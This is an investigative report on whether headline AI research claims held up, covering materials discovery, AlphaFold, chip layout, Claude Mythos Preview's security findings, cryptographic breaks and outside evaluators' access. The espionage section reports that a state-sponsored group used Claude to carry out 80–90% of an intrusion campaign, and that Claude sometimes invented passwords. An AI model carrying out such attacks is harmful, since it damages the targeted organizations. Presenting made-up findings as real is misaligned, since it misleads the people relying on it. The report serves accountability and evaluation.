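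They looked through the first 250 entries in a showcase of about 2,000, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870. For all ten, they found a matching structure type in a database of known crystals. But ten is a small sample. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new structure types among the stable crystals, which would be at least 12% of the entries. If 12% of the entries had new structure types, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 28% of the time.

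The symmetry of the whole list is stronger evidence. Its four most common symmetry types, which make up about a third of the entries, all lack a center of symmetry. In the database of known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a center of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of entries.

Cheetham and Seshadri attribute this mismatch mainly to how DFT handles similar elements. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts the metals terbium and samarium in separate positions, although they are so alike that in a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random. Mixing two elements in equal amounts lowers the free energy, which decides what forms at a given temperature, by

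*kT* ln 2

per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. An ordered arrangement survives only if its energy is lower by more than that, and the standard DFT calculation leaves the term out because it assumes absolute zero. Without the artificial order, TbSmSeO₂ has the same structure as La₂SeO₂, a known compound.

A team that included Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth trained a model on measured crystals to predict which compounds would be disordered. The team estimated that 80–84% of GNoME's stable crystals would be disordered, according to a Nature news feature. That estimate is itself a computer prediction. If it is right, between 61,000 and 76,000 ordered crystals still remain.

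Other entries are of little practical interest. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny amounts, and another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11% of the list. Robert Palgrave of University College London pointed to H₂O₁₁, which he said most high-school students would recognize as wrong (quoted in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*).

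The list also contains duplicates. Widdowson and Kurlin (2024), in *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes*, reported more than 1,000 pairs of identical files. By December 2025 the count was 1,224 exact pairs, 43 triplets and one quadruplet, and the paper presenting the list was facing calls for retraction, according to Chemical & Engineering News' *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (2025). The exact duplicates inflate the total by only about 0.3%. Near-duplicates are a more serious problem, because Kurlin estimates that over 10% of the stable crystals may be existing ones with an atom or two replaced. These undermine the claim of new discoveries, although near-duplicates are normal in a database of experiments, where several teams may measure the same compound, as Johnson, Bruno and colleagues point out in *Duplicate Dilemma*.

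DeepMind told 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the work and has since left the company, accepts that many of the crystals GNoME predicted to be ordered will turn out to be disordered. He says GNoME points to compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson said the predictions had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown cesium compounds.

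Cheetham and Seshadri qualified the claim a little over four months after the announcement. They say that GNoME produces credible overall compositions and that the underlying approach is sound. But DeepMind had only a list of proposed compounds, many of them close relatives of known ones, and calling them "technologically viable materials" went well beyond the evidence.

### What happens when chemists try to make predicted compounds

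A Florida team, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), has since tested how often database predictions match experimental results in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 compounds that three public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and examined the products with X-rays.

| What formed | Number of compounds |
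|---|---|
| The predicted structure, in a new compound | 3 |
| The predicted structure, at a new composition in a known series | 1 |
| The predicted structure, in a compound already reported | 2 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered mixture | 11 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Three clear successes in 34 targets is a rate of 9%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 23%. The targets did not come from GNoME's own list, and a different synthesis method might have produced some of the missing compounds, so the rate can't be applied directly to DeepMind's 380,000 predicted materials. The success rate also varies widely with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a single well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides.

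### A-Lab's 41 compounds

DeepMind's announcement also promoted the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at the US government's Berkeley Lab in California. On the same day, Berkeley Lab said that the A-Lab had attempted 58 new compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. AI software devised the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The targets came from the Materials Project, and the team used GNoME's data to help judge whether they were stable. Merchant and Cubuk co-wrote the A-Lab paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023).

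A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms reflect X-rays at particular angles, so each crystal produces a characteristic set of lines. When two elements alternate in a regular order, their arrangement repeats over a longer distance, which adds faint lines that are missing when the elements mix at random. The ordered and disordered versions otherwise produce similar patterns, so software can easily mistake one for the other.

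Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues reviewed the published data for all the products and concluded in early 2024 that "no new materials have been discovered in that work" (quoted in 404 Media). According to a summary by Di Gianluca and colleagues, the group concluded that about two-thirds of the products were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered targets, and that most of the others had already appeared in the literature.

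Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led A-Lab, disagreed. He told Nature that the laboratory had made the compounds it claimed to have made, without having recipes for them, and that researchers usually count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

In the *Author Correction* that Nature published in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues say that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, upholding 36 of 40 successes and finding four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed the result. They also dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". According to Kurlin, in *duplicate dilemma resolved in 2022 after being open least 1964*, the correction crossed out almost every "novel" and "discovery" in the text.

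The claim to have made new materials is overturned. Critics concluded this within months, but the journal took more than two years to correct the paper. The synthesis claim is qualified, because the success rate fell from 71% to 63% (36 of 57) and depends on counting disordered versions of the compounds as successes. A robot that can work out how to make 36 compounds without a recipe is still useful to a chemist, even if others had already made them.

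### Microsoft's "novel" compound

The same confusion recurred in January 2025, when Microsoft presented MatterGen, a model that proposes crystals with requested properties. Microsoft said the model "directly generates novel materials". To demonstrate this, the team asked it for a very hard material, chose TaCr₂O₆ from its proposals, and had it made. The product was a disordered version, in which tantalum and chromium share the same positions in the crystal.

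In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) reanalyzed Microsoft's published X-ray data and identified the product as a tantalum–chromium oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. MatterGen's training data included several entries for this oxide with the metals in artificially ordered positions. Microsoft's novelty check did not detect the match.

Part of the problem was that Microsoft's team fitted the X-ray data as if the atoms did not move. Atoms vibrate, which weakens some of the lines, and a fit that ignores this can compensate by getting the proportions of the elements wrong. Juelsholt's fit, which allowed for vibration, matched the data better and gave 43% tantalum and 57% chromium. That is closer to the known compound, which has equal amounts of the two, than to the intended one, which has one-third tantalum and two-thirds chromium. The known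 compound is also slightly stiffer than the material Microsoft's team measured, with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 181 gigapascals against 169.

Chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form such oxides over a wide range of proportions, and the sample apparently missed the exact proportions Microsoft was aiming for. Nobody had reported those proportions before, so TaCr₂O₆ could still be called a new prediction. But the claim that MatterGen had led to a new compound was overturned about 15 months after the announcement. Juelsholt did not remake the sample and acknowledges that the revised proportions may be somewhat off. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some disordered iron oxides that Microsoft's team had itself flagged.

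Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, gave MatterGen a harder task, predicting the structure of GdNiSn₄ from its chemical formula. Schoop's group and its collaborators had made the compound, whose structure type was in neither of the two databases they searched. MatterGen did not find the structure, and another model given the same task failed even with extra information about the crystal's symmetry. The test does not refute Microsoft's announcement, because it used a version of MatterGen trained on different data, a limited number of attempts, and a crystal much larger than those in the usual benchmarks.

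The same work showed that an earlier team had assigned the wrong structure to the sister compound LuNiSn₄. The Materials Project had copied this error to several related compounds, and any model could inherit it.

No one has run this kind of laboratory test on Meta's carbon capture claim. In May 2024 a team from Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology predicted that more than 100 known porous compounds would bind carbon dioxide strongly enough to help remove it from the air. Berend Smit of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne told Nature that the compounds are not viable for that purpose. The claim will remain unsettled until someone measures how well they bind carbon dioxide in ordinary air, which also contains water.

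### AlphaFold 2 and the blind test

Protein scientists have run blind tests of structure prediction since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take years. Every two years, the organizers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just measured but not published, or will soon measure. They give the amino-acid sequences to competing teams, which must submit predictions before the shapes become public. Independent assessors, who see each team's number but not its name, then compare the predictions with the measurements.

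The main score, GDT, depends on how many amino acids a prediction puts in nearly the right place. If *P*₁ is the percentage that lie within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on, then

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

A prediction with 80%, 92%, 98% and 100% at these distances scores 92.5. The organizers informally consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result, because two measurements of the same protein also differ a little.

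On November 30, 2020, DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 was "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". Its median GDT score at the 14th CASP was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins, which had no known relatives to use as templates. No other team scored close to this. The assessors had finished scoring before the announcement, so DeepMind's accuracy claim was confirmed the day it was made.

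The verdict came so quickly because the organizers had settled the contentious questions in advance. They chose the proteins and the scoring rule, and the experimenters held the answers, so DeepMind could not have trained on the answers or left out its failures. The assessors needed only the model's predictions, not access to the model. A predicted protein shape can also be checked against a single measured shape, whereas a list of proposed crystals has no equivalent reference.

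Researchers put AlphaFold to use immediately. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had spent about ten years trying to work out the structure of one protein from X-ray data, and AlphaFold's prediction let his group finish in half an hour. DeepMind released the code in July 2021, so any laboratory could then test it on its own proteins. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

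Calling AlphaFold 2 a "solution" went beyond what CASP had measured. It predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds, and it was less accurate for some proteins whose shape depends on other proteins attached to them. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with crystal structures and found a typical difference of about 1.0 ångström, versus 0.6 between two crystal structures of the same protein. They recommend treating the predictions as very good hypotheses. Drug designers who need the exact positions of a few atoms still have to measure them.

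### Google's AI co-scientist

On February 19, 2025, Google launched its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents built on its Gemini 2.0 model, with the help of a smaller blind test. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by packing themselves into virus-like particles. They wanted to know how identical pieces end up in very different species. Their experiments, not yet published at the time, had shown that the particles pick up tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter.

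The team gave the co-scientist the question, some background and earlier papers. Two days later it returned a ranked list of hypotheses with the team's unpublished answer at the top. News reports said AI had solved in two days a problem that took scientists a decade. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

About a month later, New Scientist reported that the material supplied to the system included a 2023 paper by the same group, which had already shown that these DNA elements take tails from viruses. The group had assumed then that the tails came only from viruses in the same cell. The remaining step was to recognize that the particles could also use tails from elsewhere. Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published, but said the system had put them together.

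Experiments done before anyone asked the co-scientist the question confirm that it reached the right hypothesis. But the system started much closer to the answer than news reports implied, which weakens the claim that the hypothesis was novel. Comparing the system's two days with the laboratory's ten years is also misleading. The laboratory spent much of that time on experiments, including those behind the papers the system read, and a hypothesis would still have needed testing. The test was also a single question, chosen by people who knew the answer, so it can't show how often the system's top suggestion is right.

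### Google's chip layouts

In June 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that their software could lay out a computer chip in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human experts. The software, later named AlphaChip, decides where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. It learns by trial and error to minimize a cost:

cost = wire length + *a* × congestion + *b* × density

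The weights *a* and *b* set how much crowding adds to the cost, which is only a quick estimate of a layout's quality. A chip's speed and power use become clear after other software has completed the design, so a layout with a low cost can still make a worse chip.

Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, wrote a favorable commentary for Nature and later helped lead an attempt to replicate the work. Google had released some of its code but not the chip designs it had used, so the team rebuilt missing parts and tested the method on public designs. In March 2023 it reported that commercial software and simulated annealing usually did better. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It also accepts a change that raises the cost by ∆ with probability

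e^(−∆/*T*)

where *T* starts high and gradually falls, which helps it escape from mediocre layouts early on.

On September 20, 2023, Nature warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims, and the next day it withdrew Kahng's commentary, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). In 2022, Google had already declined to publish a critical paper by some of its own researchers, saying the work did not meet its standards, and had dismissed their leader, Satrajit Chatterjee.

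Google's main objection to the replication is that Kahng's team did not first train the software on other chips, although learning from earlier designs was central to the method. Google also says the team used far less computing power, stopped training too early, and tested older types of chip. The main objection is serious, because a system that improves with practice will perform worse without it. But Google had not released a pretrained version at the time, so the team could not have tested the method as Google used it.

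Nature did not retract the AlphaChip paper, and in September 2024 it published an addendum by its authors. Google released a pretrained version of AlphaChip that month and said it had used AlphaChip in several generations of its own AI chips. Critics continued to object, including Igor Markov, who worked for Synopsys, a company that sells chip-design software. Markov and Google both have a commercial interest in the outcome of the dispute.

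The claim that AlphaChip matches or beats human experts and other software is unsettled. Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for production, but only Google can compare them with the alternatives its engineers considered for the same chips. A test like CASP would need recent designs that none of the competitors had seen, and chip companies guard such designs as trade secrets.

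## Did the claims about finding security flaws hold up?

Outsiders have confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds real flaws in important software, and that it is much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. It is less clear whether the model finds many flaws that earlier models would have missed. Some of Anthropic's broadest claims remain unsettled because most of the flaws are still secret.

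A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are different skills, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

On April 7, 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities "in every major operating system and every major web browser". They said the model had found thousands that were probably of high or critical severity. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Almost all the findings had needed no human help after the first instruction.

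Anthropic also claimed a large improvement over its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who gets in, and other defenses.

The post gives the number of attempts behind some of its findings. The OpenBSD flaw came out of about a thousand runs that cost almost $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

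Carlini and colleagues gave few details of the other flaws. Over 99% had no patch (a fix from the software's maintainers), so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Withholding them is normal practice in security research, where finders usually give maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Anthropic also kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners in a program called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify.

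### Committing to a secret finding

A lab can keep a document private and later prove that it had it on a certain date. It runs the document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing even one comma gives a different string. When the lab later releases the document, anyone can run the same function and check that the strings match.

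This works because nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the document or find a second document with the same hash. Anthropic's April hashes are 224 bits long, so a lab trying to cheat would need about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts to prepare two documents with the same hash in advance.

Anthropic published 15 such hashes with its April post, for exploits and reports mentioned in the post. It promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainers. For anything reported by April 7, that meant by August 20. Anthropic has since set up a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers the description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings, so the company can't quietly change a rating afterward.

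A hash shows that a file existed, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues note that the files could even be empty. A lab could also publish a hundred hashes and release only the ten files that turned out well. Anthropic guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries visible in its ledger. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Proving a date requires a copy of the ledger that an outsider saved at the time.

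By November, the dashboard listed more than 90 public entries in the CVE catalog, the standard register of known vulnerabilities. They include flaws in Linux and FreeBSD, and one in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines. The April post had described an unnamed flaw in a program of that kind, but only a document that matches the April hash can show that the Firecracker flaw is the same one. The claim about "every major operating system" remains unsettled because it would include Windows and macOS, and the dashboard covers only open-source software.

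### Firefox and curl

In April 2026 Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had found 271 security bugs in Firefox, all fixed in version 150. Mozilla had run the model on its own code. Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). A high rating means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug.

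SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* soon questioned the number, noting that the official advisory credited only three CVE entries to Claude and inferring that many of the other bugs were probably minor. About two weeks after its announcement, Mozilla replied that it groups the bugs its own staff find into a few large entries, which held 316 bugs in that release. The three credited entries were for flaws that Anthropic had reported earlier. In June, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) still reduced the 271 to "roughly three", but Mozilla's breakdown shows that this is a misreading. Mozilla also made public 12 of the bug reports, which it would normally have kept private for months.

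Mozilla's fixes confirm that the model finds serious flaws in heavily tested software, but they are weaker evidence that it can exploit them. Mozilla rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes, usually without checking whether an attack would work. Most bugs are not enough on their own to compromise the browser.

The fixes also don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Anthropic says the 271 bugs are more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system for running models on its code, testing the suspected bugs and discarding duplicates. Mozilla credits both the better models and the better system. Separating their effects would require running both models through the same system with the same budget.

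The result for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, was far more modest. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview but never got access. Someone else ran the model and sent him a report, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, on daniel.haxx.se. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours, curl's security team had accepted only one, which was low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

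Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. He granted that those tools came first and had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software. He also praised the rest of the report, which clearly described about twenty bugs with hardly any false alarms.

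Stenberg's team confirmed one in five reported vulnerabilities, while outside firms have confirmed 94% of the Claude findings they reviewed for Anthropic. Both figures can be right, because the share of correct reports depends partly on how many real flaws the model can find in a program. If a scan raises four false alarms in every large program, 94% of its reports will be correct in a program with 60 such flaws, but only 20% in a program with one. Stenberg's team also applied a stricter standard than the outside firms, which count a flaw as valid even if it is already known or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

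Mythos Preview found little in curl that other tools had missed. But new reports of suspected problems reached Stenberg while he was still drafting his post, so the model may not have found everything. The result doesn't show how well the model can exploit flaws, because nobody asked it to attack curl.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with access to Claude Mythos Preview, tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level exercises in breaking into prepared systems. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. AISI also uses two simulated networks in which an attack requires many steps in sequence. One involves a 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model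 to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish the attack on the other network.

That was an early version of the model. In May AISI tested a newer one, which The Decoder reports was the version Anthropic's partners received. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six on the first network could easily be chance, but no model had finished the second network before.

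AISI's test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The two versions also explain a disagreement among outsiders. Some critics argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that this was nearly true of the early version. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On that index, the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

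Much of the evidence for the leap comes from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Only the fourth, AISI's simulated networks, had no such link. But supporting a benchmark doesn't let a company choose its own score, and all four sets of results back Anthropic's claim of a leap in writing exploits. That claim was therefore confirmed about two months after Anthropic made it, though the size of the leap is uncertain.

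Epoch AI reached no such verdict on finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organizations, the number of newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so many more people began looking for flaws. Earlier models might have found the same ones with as much funding. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

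### Were the smaller models told where to look?

Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested whether small, cheap models could find the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE uses various companies' models in its own system for finding vulnerabilities, so it gains if the choice of model matters little. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tried, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognized the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

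Fort told these models where to look. He cut out the relevant function, gave it to them with some background, and asked them to assess it. Mythos Preview started with a whole project and an instruction to find a vulnerability, although Anthropic's system assigned each copy of the model one file to focus on. Fort says his tests do not show that small models can find and exploit such flaws on their own. Press coverage was less careful. The Decoder, for example, ran the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

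A reader of Fort's post suggested showing the models the FreeBSD function after the flaw had been fixed. Fort ran six models three times each on the corrected code, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time. A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw, so the eight successes out of eight are weak evidence of skill. At a false alarm rate of two-thirds, checking a program with 10,000 functions and one real flaw would produce more than 6,000 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function still looks much like a faulty one.

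Later attempts gave the models less help. AISLE built a simple system in which small models scan a whole codebase without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports new bugs in FreeBSD that the maintainers have confirmed. An outside researcher, clearbluejar, then ran this kind of system with two freely downloadable models on about 50 files that included the FreeBSD flaw. Both seemed to miss it at first, but a rerun found it among 30 false alarms. An extra checking step cut the false alarms to five. Searching 50 files is much harder than judging one function, but choosing those files still required knowing roughly where the flaw was.

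Niels Provos, who wrote the flawed BSD code, also reproduced the discovery of the 27-year-old flaw with Opus 4.6 and two other models, according to flyingpenguin. Provos already knew about that flaw, but flyingpenguin reports that his system also found new ones.

All these attempts bear on Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding vulnerabilities. They show that a good system around a weaker model can find serious flaws, including at least one that Anthropic had showcased. We don't yet know whether Mythos Preview finds more for the same money, because nobody has published a comparison of both kinds of model searching the same untouched code with equal budgets. Fort's work barely tests the claim about exploits. His models could discuss how an attack might work, but he did not ask them to build and run one.

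### What the patch counts show

A patch is good evidence that a flaw was real, since maintainers have little reason to fix one that doesn't exist. Anthropic's dashboard tracks how many reported flaws have patches, and Openwall (2026) copied its figures on the first day.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
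| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* welcomed the discoveries but called it strange that almost none had been patched. It described Anthropic's refusal to release details as "a big problem".

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had given three reasons for the low number in May. The 90-day period had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fixes, and many maintainers were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

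The first reason no longer explains much, because by November more than five months had passed since Anthropic reported the first 1,596 flaws. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still be unpatched. The true share may be somewhat different, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. It remains plausible that maintainers are overloaded, but also that they consider many of the reported flaws unimportant. An unpatched flaw may still be real and serious, so the patch count is only a minimum for the number of valid findings.

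Better evidence about validity comes from six security firms that Anthropic hired to check its findings. By November, they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and judged 6,009 (94%) valid, according to Anthropic (2026). Because the firms were working for Anthropic, their check was not fully independent. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that.

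Most of the flaws reviewed were real, but many were less serious than Mythos Preview had rated them. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 91% of them real, but only 62% both real and of high or critical severity. If the same rate held for all 6,202, about 3,900 would be real and that severe, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim of "thousands".

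The dashboard gives a more flattering figure, with the firms' severity rating matching Claude's exactly in 88% of 1,868 cases, close to the 89% that Anthropic reported in April. Most of those cases were flaws that both rated high. Of the 302 that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170, or 56%, and lowered most of the others to high. The comparison also includes only findings on the ledger. Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so the ledger may leave out many that the firms downgraded.

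These numbers cover all of Anthropic's models, so they can't show what Mythos Preview added. They do confirm that Claude models have found hundreds of real flaws in open-source software. The claim of thousands of high-severity and critical flaws is unsettled because it depends on an extrapolation and on firms that Anthropic pays.

### HAWK and RSA-896

Two claims about cryptography were much easier to settle because the evidence was public and complete. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Experts had reviewed it for two years, and it was not yet in use. Anthropic said the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, where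 *k* bits means an attacker needs about 2^*k* steps. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They knew the scheme best and had strong reasons to defend it, so their withdrawal is about as convincing as independent confirmation of a serious weakness can be. The withdrawal doesn't show how much the researcher contributed, or whether the work took 60 hours and about $100,000, as Anthropic says.

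Checking the second claim doesn't require an expert. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger number. Finding the factors of 3,233 takes some searching, but anyone told they are 53 and 61 can check by multiplying. The same is true of RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored using Claude on September 19, 2026. Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu of Cognition had factored an 862-bit number with his company's AI agent, breaking the 829-bit record set in 2020.

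Publishing the factors of RSA-896 confirmed the claim to have factored it, because an ordinary computer can multiply them in far less than a second. That check doesn't show what the AI did. PostQuantum.com reports that in both cases AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, which is an engineering achievement rather than a new way to factor numbers.

Weis also said that many organizations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some older systems still use. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much computation as factoring an 896-bit one, by the standard estimate for the fastest known method. The warning is plausible, but it will remain unconfirmed until someone factors a number of that size.

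### The espionage campaign of 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. It also said that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, names none of the victims.

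Outsiders had almost nothing to examine. Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report left out indicators of compromise (the internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to search their own records for the same intruder). Others doubted that the attack was as autonomous as claimed. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group questioned how attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

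Anthropic corrected one detail a day after publication. It had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The rate it first reported was hundreds of times higher, and readers had no data they could have used to catch the mistake.

The indicators that critics requested would help confirm that the campaign took place, and perhaps who was behind it, but not the 80–90% figure. A victim's records show which commands arrived, but not whether a person or a model wrote them, although very high speed would suggest a machine. To check the percentage, an outsider would need Anthropic's logs of the attackers' sessions and a definition of "work". The definition matters because if a model carries out 995 commands and a person makes five decisions, the model has done 99.5% of the actions, even though the campaign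 may have depended on those five decisions.

AISI's 2026 tests make the report more plausible, since they show models carrying out long attacks without help. But those models were newer than the ones available in September 2025, when Anthropic detected the campaign, and the simulated networks had no defenders. The claim that AI did most of the work remains unsettled.

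## What access do outside evaluators get, and what can they conclude from it?

Some outside evaluators use a released model like any customer, while others spend weeks inside a company working with its data and staff. Deeper access lets them answer harder questions, but it usually gives the company more say over what they publish. In 2026 the nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

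### Five kinds of access

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of a released model | The tester | Normally nobody |
| Early access before release | The tester, often with free use of the model | The developer, through a non-disclosure agreement |
| Access with safeguards removed | The tester or a government | The developer, and testers who hold back dangerous details |
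| Internal data and staff | A nonprofit's donors, or the developer if it hires a firm | The developer, by redacting |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government, within its agreements with the developer |

A tester with public access can find out what customers get, but cannot examine the version behind an announcement if the company released a different one, as OpenAI did with o3. The company can also change a model that runs on its own servers. If the model is downloadable, the tester can keep a copy that the company cannot change.

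Evaluators who want to study a leading US model before its release need the developer's cooperation. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR partnered with developers on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, from Chinese developers that offer models for download.

Early access lets testers raise problems while the developer can still fix them, but the model may change before release. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team, tested GPT-4 before its 2023 launch. It said that a reliable judgment would require access to the final version and the chance to train the model further itself. The UK's AISI also first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and a newer version later did better.

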